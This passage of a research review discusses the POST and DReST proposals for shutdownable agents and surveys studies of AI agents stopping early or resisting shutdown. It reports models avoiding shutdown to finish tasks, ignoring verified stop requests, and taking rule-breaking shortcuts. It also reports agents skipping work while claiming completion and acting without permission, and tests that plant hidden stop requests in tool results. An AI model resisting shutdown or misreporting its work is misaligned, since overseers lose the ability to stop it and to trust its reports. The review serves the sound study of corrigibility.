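An agent can also violate POST without having a length preference. One that always takes a long trajectory scoring 10 over a short one scoring 7 violates it, even if it would choose at random between equally good trajectories. Under POST, an agent may not reliably choose one trajectory over another of a different length for any reason, including a better score.

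### Does an EOS token count as shutdown?

Ending a response is usually not a shutdown, so a model that tends to emit EOS tokens early or late doesn't necessarily violate POST. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the agent receiving a specific signal to shut itself down. On this definition, if the signal arrives at timestep 5 in both cases, a robot wrecked by a car at timestep 2 has a trajectory of the same length as a robot that works until timestep 5.

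A 200-token answer and a 2,000-token answer can likewise belong to trajectories of the same length, and POST allows preferences between such trajectories. So a model could satisfy POST and still always answer briefly.

The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* proposes that AI companies give agents clear ways to affect the length of their trajectories, such as emitting a stop token, requesting more time or spending resources to stay operational. Companies would then train the agents to satisfy POST. If emitting a stop token really ended the agent's run, reliably emitting it early or late would violate POST.

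This would work better with a separate token for shutdown. If the token that ends each response also meant shutdown, training the model to answer concisely could teach it to shut down early, and training it to vary its shutdown time could make it stop halfway through an answer.

### Refusing to pay for a different shutdown time

Thornley argues that agents that satisfy POST need not resist shutdown at random, even if they choose randomly between different lengths, because capable agents outside training are never certain when shutdown will happen. Whether such an agent allows or resists shutdown, it should give every possible length some probability. It is therefore choosing between lotteries that include the same lengths, and POST does not require that choice to be random.

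Such choices fall under a second condition, Neutrality, which requires that the agent never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley derives it from POST and some assumptions about competent agents. An ice cream shop where the spin of a wheel decides your flavour illustrates the main assumption. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between shutdown times has no reason to give anything up to change their probabilities.

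In their later version, Cullen and colleagues give the example of a model drafting a speech for a mayor. The model can either leave the chances of shutdown alone or spend some time changing them and produce a worse draft.

| Choice | Shutdown at 60,000 timesteps | Shutdown at 110,000 timesteps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
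| Influence shutdown | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises expected score influences shutdown, because doing so raises its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Influencing shutdown lowers the score from 4 to 3 if shutdown is early and from 9 to 8 if it is late, so the neutral agent does not influence it.

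### A reward for varying the length

The reward that trains agents to satisfy POST is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent makes the same choice in many rounds, without any record of its earlier choices. In round i, an option with score c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the best score available at the chosen length.

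The factor c/m compares an option only with others of the same length. In one training prompt, where a model must write a policy memo, the short options score 7 and 6 and the long ones score 10 and 8. In the first round, the best short option and the best long option both earn 1, even though the long one scores three points higher. The worse options earn 0.86 and 0.80.

The other factor penalises repetition. With two lengths and λ = 0.8, an agent that has picked the long option ten times in a row earns 0.33 for picking the best long option again and 3.05 for picking the best short one. Over 32 rounds, always picking the best long option earns about 9.2 in total, whereas tossing a fair coin to choose between the best long and best short options earns about 35.3 on average. The agent has no record of earlier rounds, so it cannot alternate deliberately and has to choose at random. Cullen and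 colleagues cite a proof that any policy maximising this reward picks each length equally often and takes the best option available at that length.

They first tested DReST on small networks that moved around grids of up to five by five squares and collected coins. Entering one square delayed shutdown. The researchers measured "neutrality" as the entropy of the choice between lengths, which is 0 when the agent always picks the same length and 1 when it picks two lengths equally often. On unfamiliar grids, networks trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained with DReST scored 0.75 using PPO and 0.77 using A2C, another policy gradient method.

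The DReST networks also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary PPO and A2C networks. On the training grids, though, the ordinary PPO network did better than its DReST counterpart, 95% to 89%. The researchers suggest that choosing lengths at random reduced overfitting to the training grids.

### What the language models chose

The main language-model experiment is in the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts built from 40 task families and 7 wording templates. Each prompt offered a better and a worse short trajectory and a better and a worse long one. Each model went through the prompts once, with 32 rounds per prompt.

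The researchers then tested the models on 500 new prompts from other task families and 500 prompts like the mayor's speech. They read the probability of each option directly and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Model | Probability of a long trajectory | Probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts on which influencing was the likelier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.995 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
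| Qwen, after DReST | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.789 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.502 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

After training, both models chose short and long trajectories almost equally often, and almost never took the worse option of either length. DReST had therefore taught them to satisfy POST in these written choices, including for unfamiliar tasks.

The effect also carried over to choices between lotteries, which the training prompts did not contain. Qwen's probability of influencing shutdown fell from above 0.5 to well below it, and Llama's, already below 0.5, fell further. More random choices alone cannot explain these changes, because they would have moved both probabilities towards 0.5.

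The models still fell short of Neutrality, which requires that they never make this kind of sacrifice to influence shutdown. When the software samples answers, Qwen still does so about 30% of the time. When the software always takes the most probable answer, Qwen does so on fewer than 1% of prompts, so the training looks much more successful under that setting.

The experiment compared each model before and after DReST training. It did not include a model trained on the same prompts with an ordinary reward, so it can't show how much of the change came from DReST rather than from practice with this kind of question.

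### What the untrained models show

Before DReST, Qwen chose the long trajectory 99.5% of the time. By Thornley's definition, that is very close to a preference for the long trajectories on offer. But it does not show a preference for length, because the long trajectories could also have better scores. In the policy memo prompt, a model that chose only by score would pick the long option and get 10 instead of 7.

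Llama is a less clear case. The paper counts it as having preferences between lengths, though it gave long trajectories an average probability of only 0.789. Its average neutrality score was 0.709, close to the score of about 0.74 it would have had if it had given long trajectories that same probability on every prompt. Llama must therefore have been undecided on many prompts, rather than making firm choices that varied between prompts. Under the strict definition, it lacked a preference on the prompts where it was undecided.

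The test of influencing shutdown does not distinguish a preference for length from a preference for score either. Influencing shutdown raised the expected score on all 500 prompts, so a model that sought only a high score would have done it every time, as would a model that sought a longer running time.

Neither untrained model consistently behaved like either of these. Llama's average probability of influencing shutdown was below one half. The model may have miscalculated the expected scores, given extra weight to the stated loss of quality, or avoided the option because it involved interfering with shutdown.

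With a larger penalty for influencing shutdown, the option with the higher expected score would no longer be the one with the longer running time. In the mayor's speech example, the penalty is 1 point at either shutdown time. If it were d points, influencing shutdown would give an expected score of 7.5 − d, compared with 6.0 for leaving the chances alone, so it would raise the expected score only if d were below 1.5. At d = 2, the expected score would be 5.5, and a model that still reliably influenced shutdown would be giving up half a point for something other than score. A longer running time would be a plausible reason, but the experimenter would still need to rule out effects of wording.

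This also changes how to interpret the DReST results. The training may have weakened a preference for longer running times, or it may have stopped the models from choosing a different length to get a better score. The distinction matters for whether the untrained models had a length preference, but not for the shutdown proposal, because POST requires both changes.

### Controls

Three control tests of 200 prompts each checked whether the models had simply learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown. In the first, influencing shutdown raised both the expected score and the score at each shutdown time. In the second, it did not lower the score at either time. In the third, it lowered both the expected score and the score at each time.

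After DReST, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown in the first test, was close to indifferent in the second and weakly avoided it in the third. Neutrality predicts this pattern, except that Qwen should reliably refuse to influence shutdown in the third test.

Llama also tended not to influence shutdown in the first two tests, even when doing so gave a better score at each shutdown time. A neutral agent would take that improvement. Llama may therefore have learned to leave shutdown alone in general, which would lower its rate in the main test without making it neutral about length.

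In the first version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues compared DReST with an ordinary reward, which they did not do in the later experiment. They trained one Llama-3.2-3B model with each reward, using 400 prompts about collecting coins in a grid. On 1,000 test prompts, the model trained with the ordinary reward chose the long trajectory every time, while the DReST model chose it 436 times.

They then gave both models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. The 47% is close to chance, so it might reflect only a general habit of choosing at random. The models may also have been trying to maximise their score, since the longer trajectory always offered a more valuable coin in training, and the example test prompt labels influencing the overseer as the way to maximise expected value.

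The DReST model's explanations do not help identify a goal. When it chose to delay shutdown in the grid, it wrote that the button gave access to the more valuable coin. When it chose not to, it wrote that pressing the button would bring no immediate advantage. It wrote these reasons after giving its answer, so the written reasoning could not have produced the choice.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may prefer to keep running when nobody has asked it to stop, and still shut down on request. A dog, for example, may prefer eating something it finds in the street to leaving it, but drop it when asked. Thorstad makes this point about Thornley's theorems, but it also applies to the mayor's speech. The prompt gives probabilities of shutdown and contains no request, so choosing to influence those probabilities does not show that the model would disobey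 a request to shut down.

### The loss of performance

Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short trajectory or press a button for more time and collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while an agent that splits its choices evenly gets 1.5 on average. If the longer trajectory offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5. The loss in coins can grow without limit, although with two lengths it is always less than half of what the ordinary agent collects.

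If POST applied to response length, it would clearly reduce accuracy in the parity task. A model that chose with equal probability between the one-token guess and the full calculation would be right 75% of the time instead of 100%.

Thorstad compares the reasoning behind POST to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will have more money if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, but this leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. An agent that does its best for each trajectory length similarly ignores the benefit of getting a longer one.

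Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax argument fails because people would rather pay tax and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. An agent that satisfies POST does not prefer a good long trajectory to a worse short one, so it can ignore the difference without acting against its preferences. His answer defends the agent's reasoning, but the agent's user still gets fewer coins.

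Thornley's main defence is that agents outside training rarely face a choice between fixed lengths. When shutdown times are uncertain, a neutral agent need not choose at random and can still invest for the future. In one example, an agent can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Under Thornley's extended condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up each option's value across the possible shutdown times, ignoring how likely each time is given its choice. If dollars count equally at both times, taking the money now is worth 1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

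But Thornley also gives an example in which neutrality loses the agent money. An agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Honest work gives it a 99% chance of continuing, and theft only 1%. The expected total is about $100 for work and $3 for theft, but a neutral agent steals, because theft pays $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

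Thornley responds that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal, since it won't give anything up to resist. This limits the harm from such choices, but the initial loss remains, and someone has to notice the problem.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They measure the share of coins an agent collects out of those available at its chosen trajectory length, so an agent that takes the only coin on a short trajectory gets the maximum score. They explain that measuring total coins would reward agents for reliably choosing longer trajectories, which POST forbids. They leave testing ordinary usefulness to future work, so the size of the loss in realistic tasks is still unknown.

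### An experiment on length alone

To find out whether training creates a length preference, researchers could train copies of one model with different length incentives and then offer them choices that differ only in length. Four versions would separate the main explanations:

1. a reward for correct answers, with the loss summed over tokens and divided by a constant
2. the same, with a small penalty per token
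3. the same, with a small bonus per token
4. the same reward as the first version, but with GRPO's division by response length.

All four versions would use the same prompts, length limit and EOS token, and each would need several training runs. The fourth would show whether an optimisation bias can affect later choices when the reward has no length incentive.

After training, the researchers would offer each model a short answer or a long one, with the same score for both. They would repeat the test with options that differ in number of turns or in time until shutdown, and they would reverse the order of the options and reword them. They would also include choices unrelated to length, to check whether training had changed how the models answer such questions in general. For some choices, the software should make the model carry out the option it picked, unlike in the DReST tests, where the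 60,000 or 110,000 timesteps existed only in the prompt.

The equal scores for short and long answers would have to be believable. A model trained with a per-token penalty may become worse at long answers, and could then pick short ones because it is more likely to get them right. The researchers could guarantee the same score whatever the model writes, or measure each model's accuracy at both lengths and adjust the scores to compensate for any difference.

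If the second and third versions write answers of very different lengths but make the same choices, training has changed their length tendencies without creating a detectable preference. If they reliably make opposite choices when scores are equal, and still do so under new wording, they have length preferences in the behavioural sense. If this happens for tokens but not for running time, the preferences are about responses, and we can infer little from them about shutdown.

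Giving the shorter answer a lower score would also show whether a model had learned the trade-off used in its training. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, saving 1,000 tokens is worth 0.1, or a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. A model that had learned this trade-off would choose an answer 1,000 tokens shorter if its score were up to 0.1 lower, but no more. A model that switched at some other point could still have a length preference, but the strength of that preference would not match the training incentive.

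Cullen and colleagues' first language-model experiment used part of this design by training the same starting model with two different rewards. Its main limitation here is that the more valuable coin was always on the longer trajectory. If the coins had equal value, the ordinary reward would favour neither length, so a model that still chose the longer trajectory every time could not be choosing it for the coins.

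## Observations of working agents: stopping early and carrying on

Working AI agents rarely choose between options that differ only in length, so when users see an agent stop too early or carry on too long, something other than length could usually explain it. These users' reports cover much longer tasks than the training experiments, but they are consistent with more explanations.

### Large tasks that ended early

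In 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early on large, difficult tasks, skipping large parts of the work and giving poor reasons for stopping, although he had told them to be thorough. Sometimes he set exact conditions for stopping, and the model would check them, find that its work did not yet meet them, and stop anyway.

He saw this most when he had not split the task into smaller pieces. It also happened when the model only had to improve a number it could easily measure, especially after a stretch without progress. He doesn't think the models were clearly aware of misbehaving, though they often recognised the problem when he asked about it.

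A model that stops despite being told to continue may prefer shorter runs enough to disobey, or it may simply expect no further progress. Greenblatt believed that more work would have helped, but the models may not have expected this.

### Possible causes

The first cause Greenblatt suspects is length penalties. Developers may penalize a model for using tokens, time or money during training, and a penalty that suits short training tasks can be too large for long ones. At 0.000001 per token, 10,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by only 0.01, but 500,000 reduce it by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The penalty can also be calculated exactly, while progress on a long task is often hard to measure.

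Anthropic has not published enough about its training to test this. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) lists model training among the company's tools for reducing verbosity. This confirms that Anthropic does some training on length, but not that it penalizes long tasks.

Another possible cause is the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. When the window fills up, the software around an agent can replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Greenblatt suspects that much of the training used software without compaction, so a run ended when the window was full. The model would then have learned to finish before the limit, as with other cut-off responses, and might still do so when compaction is available.

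He often saw Opus 4.5 stop just before its context window filled. But Opus 4.6, with a window of a million tokens, often stopped well short of the limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. He adds that stopping before compaction may be sensible, because agents often do worse after it, but he objects that the models claimed to have finished instead of giving that reason.

Selection effects could also make agents stop early without any bias towards stopping, because a mistaken decision to stop ends the whole run and a mistaken decision to continue wastes only a little time. If an agent has 200 opportunities to stop and wrongly takes each with a probability of 0.5%, about 63% of its runs will end early. Greenblatt doubts that this explains most of the early stopping he saw, because he strongly instructed the models to be thorough and never saw them being unreasonably thorough.

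He also suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid endless loops, and that the models now treat any lack of progress as a loop. This would fit with models stopping early after a stretch without progress.

When several copies of a model work on one project, a false belief that the project is complete can spread through their shared notes. Greenblatt saw later copies keep this belief despite evidence against it. Anthropic describes a related weakness in an article about building applications with Claude, in which agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A Claude agent that checked the work sometimes found real faults, then convinced itself to approve the work anyway.

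Greenblatt suggests that models with these habits might lean towards shutdown instead of avoiding it. He would expect a model to avoid shutdown only in situations where, during training, further work added more reward than the length penalty removed, and to favour it elsewhere. He is unsure whether the training would carry over to shutdown. Finishing a task does not shut a model down, so a habit of finishing early might not affect how the model responds to shutdown.

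### Replies and reports of the opposite

One reply to Greenblatt attributed early stopping to pretraining, where a model learns how stories and other texts usually end. Once an agent's record of its work starts to read like a final chapter, the model is most likely to continue it with an ending. On this account, early stopping would not require reinforcement learning.

In another reply, the writer passed on claims from others that training environments commonly check only part of the task they set. If a model can predict that the grading program will check only three parts out of ten, doing the other seven adds no reward, so even a tiny per-token penalty would favour skipping them.

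This could explain skipped work better than a general preference for short runs. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. A program that never checked which files the agent had opened would give this behaviour full reward, although the study did not examine how developers had trained the agents.

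A developer of weather-forecasting models reported the opposite tendency in Opus 4.6. A chatbot based on the model offered to re-run an analysis and asked whether that sounded good. The developer said goodbye and mentioned being busy, and the chatbot treated this as permission to go ahead. The developer suspected that AI companies had trained models so hard against giving up that they were now biased towards acting.

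The goodbye was ambiguous because it came in reply to a question about whether to proceed. But the report shows that two experienced users can form opposite impressions of the same model. Both impressions depend on which runs people remember and write about, because people have little to report when an agent stops at the right time.

Changes to the software around a model can also affect users' impressions. In spring 2026, Anthropic investigated complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, and traced them to three changes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its messages short. The last change lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. These changes did not affect Opus 4.5, so they cannot explain Greenblatt's observations of that model.

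Newer models have drawn complaints about carrying on too long. In *Astra for Coding*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "relentless in its pursuit of completion". He set it the ambitious goal of building a new version of the Python programming language and gave it full control of the process. It ran for 35 hours, used about 4 billion tokens and produced nothing of value to him. The long run may reflect his instructions more than a tendency of the model to run long.

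### Finishing before the context window fills

In 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish when it seemed to be running out of context (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, so it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

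Cognition fixed the problem by switching on a million-token window but still limiting use to 200,000 tokens, which restored the model's normal behaviour. This suggests that the model was responding to an expected cut-off, since a general preference for short runs should not disappear when the window merely appears larger. However, Cognition's account, as Nolan reports it, gives no success rates.

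Cognition's launch announcement, *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025), also said the same model let Devin run longer because it was good at testing its own code. A model can therefore work longer than its predecessors and still rush the end of a task.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Compaction didn't solve the problem, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the window and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, and its *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behaviour was gone. However, Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 stop just before its window filled. Different tasks and software may explain the disagreement, since Anthropic was testing agents that built applications under its own control program.

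By July 2026, Cognition trusted Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. This is a promotional customer story, so it is weak evidence about how often the newer model stops early.

### Early endings in controlled tests

Benchmarks count every run, so they avoid the selection bias in users' reports. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,050 simulated business tasks, such as booking deliveries or updating documents. A reference program needed between 64,000 and 1 million tokens of interaction to complete each task. In some runs, an agent submitted a final answer that failed after completing less than a quarter of the goals and using less than half of the permitted tool calls. These runs made up 2.4% of failed answers on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest.

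Larger tasks offer more opportunities to stop, which could explain some of this increase. But those extra opportunities don't seem to explain the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In its failed answers, the median share of goals completed fell from 66.7% on the smallest tasks to 1.2% on the largest. The largest tasks were roughly 16 times the size of the smallest, so 1.2% of one is equivalent to about 19% of a small task. The model apparently stopped after doing less total work on large tasks than on small ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's median fell to 17.1% on the largest tasks, equivalent to almost three small tasks, so repeated opportunities to stop remain a plausible explanation for that model.

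The context window does not explain every early stop either. On one of the largest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using a tenth of its tool calls, although no compaction had taken place. When the software asked it to confirm, it submitted again.

On 50 financial tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the main test and 84% of the time when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's Codex. Codex differed in how it presented tools and managed context, among other things, so the comparison doesn't identify which change helped. But we would not expect such a large difference if the model had a fixed preference for short runs.

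Some agents stop early because they haven't found the next step. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents acting on behalf of patients, 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended when the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, mainly because it had not found the route to completing the case. Supplying a verified route raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark 1.2's from 44.0% to 97.2%. Most of these two models' failures therefore came from missing information rather than a tendency to avoid further work.

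Other agents may not check whether they have finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) attributes many early exits by 17 models to weak checking of their own work, though agents also often ran out of time. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a control program that lets an agent stop only when there is evidence that the task is complete. When agents started from incomplete work, none of 66 runs ended without such evidence, compared with 40 of 66 under an ordinary control program. The stricter program does not change the model, so its success does little to explain why the model tried to stop.

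### Shutdown and unfinished tasks

Several tests have found that some agents resist shutdown when a task is unfinished, even though agents can also stop too soon. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

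Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

The models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. Thorstad reports that when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, told three leading models to keep requesting problems and let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. A self-preservation motive would have given the model more reason to resist replacement, so the earlier resistance looks more like a misunderstanding about which instruction took priority.

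Resistance also depends on whether an agent can finish its task in a permitted way. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an approved method and a rule-breaking shortcut. In two of the tasks, the shortcut interfered with a shutdown. Agents took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, whereas stressing the importance of success had no comparable effect. The increase was measured across all seven tasks, not just the two involving shutdown, but it suggests that agents broke rules mainly when they could not otherwise finish.

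Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored from Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged that these actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at an independent goal.

### Shutdown requests in the middle of work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested shutdown requests in a wider range of situations. They cut off records of working agents at different points and inserted a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the software to check the request's digital signature. Proposing more work also counted as non-compliance. The 150 records came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions. Testing seven models with six requests at ten positions in each record gave 63,000 tests.

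Non-compliance was rare overall, at 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, at 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid an unauthorised request to stop in a file or database result. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
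|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the request's signature, but kept going in 23% of tests when it could not. Doubt about who sent the request therefore seems to cause much of the failure to stop. Qwen never stopped for a hidden request, and it often described requests as suspicious even when it could have checked them. Ignoring a suspected attack is different from resisting a legitimate shutdown, although an operator would see the agent continue in both cases.

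Some models continued even after the software had confirmed the signature, so doubt doesn't explain everything. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after such a confirmation. Across the three sets of records, models gave the task's priority as the reason in 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, and said that the work was nearly finished in another 5% to 14%. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that one request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had a completed fix to submit.

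These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but other results also suggest that the models wanted to finish the task. In all three sets, models were most compliant when the request said that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which left nothing to finish. But that message didn't mention shutting down the model, so it was also a weaker test of resistance. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end. A desire to finish might grow as the work nears completion, while a desire for more running time would not obviously do so. But on Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked around the middle and then fell.

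The tests had other limits. The models saw recorded work, and the stop command did not shut anything down. Other language models could easily recognise the benchmark records as tests, though the developers' sessions looked about as realistic as ordinary use. Because the tests began with a request to stop, they could not show whether a model would try to prevent such a request, or seek shutdown without being asked, as Greenblatt suggests some might.

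### Stopping too soon and resisting interruption

An agent that cares about completing its task could both finish early and resist interruption, even though these seem to call for opposite preferences about length. Suppose an agent has made one pass through a job and estimates a 95% chance that the work is complete. Fifty more steps of checking would raise this to 97%. If a complete job is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.001, the checking would add 0.02 and subtract 0.05, so the agent finishes. If the true chance is only 40%, its user sees it stop far too soon.

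Suppose an operator interrupts the same agent halfway through another job. Stopping would earn 0, while 50 more steps would give it a 90% chance of completing the work, for an expected value of 0.85 after subtracting the penalty for those steps. The agent carries on. It applies the same small penalty to extra steps in both cases, and only its estimate of what they would achieve differs. It would stop if it gave more weight to the operator's request, so its resistance shows how it ranks requests against tasks, not that it values a longer run.

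When Sonnet 4.5 expected its context to run out, it rushed to finish and left work undone. In one ShutdownMod request, the agent was told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately. Kimi K3 continued, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Both models were apparently trying to deliver something before their tokens ran out, although Sonnet 4.5 stopped too soon and Kimi K3 carried on too long. When models couldn't check signatures, the token-budget request had the highest non-compliance rate of any request, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench.

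An agent could also show both patterns without weighing costs and benefits. Training might teach it to write a final report whenever its work looks complete, and to issue the next command whenever a step is unfinished. In 77% of the 502 non-compliant responses that Biyani and colleagues recorded without the signature check, the agent continued the task without refusing the request or asking to postpone it.
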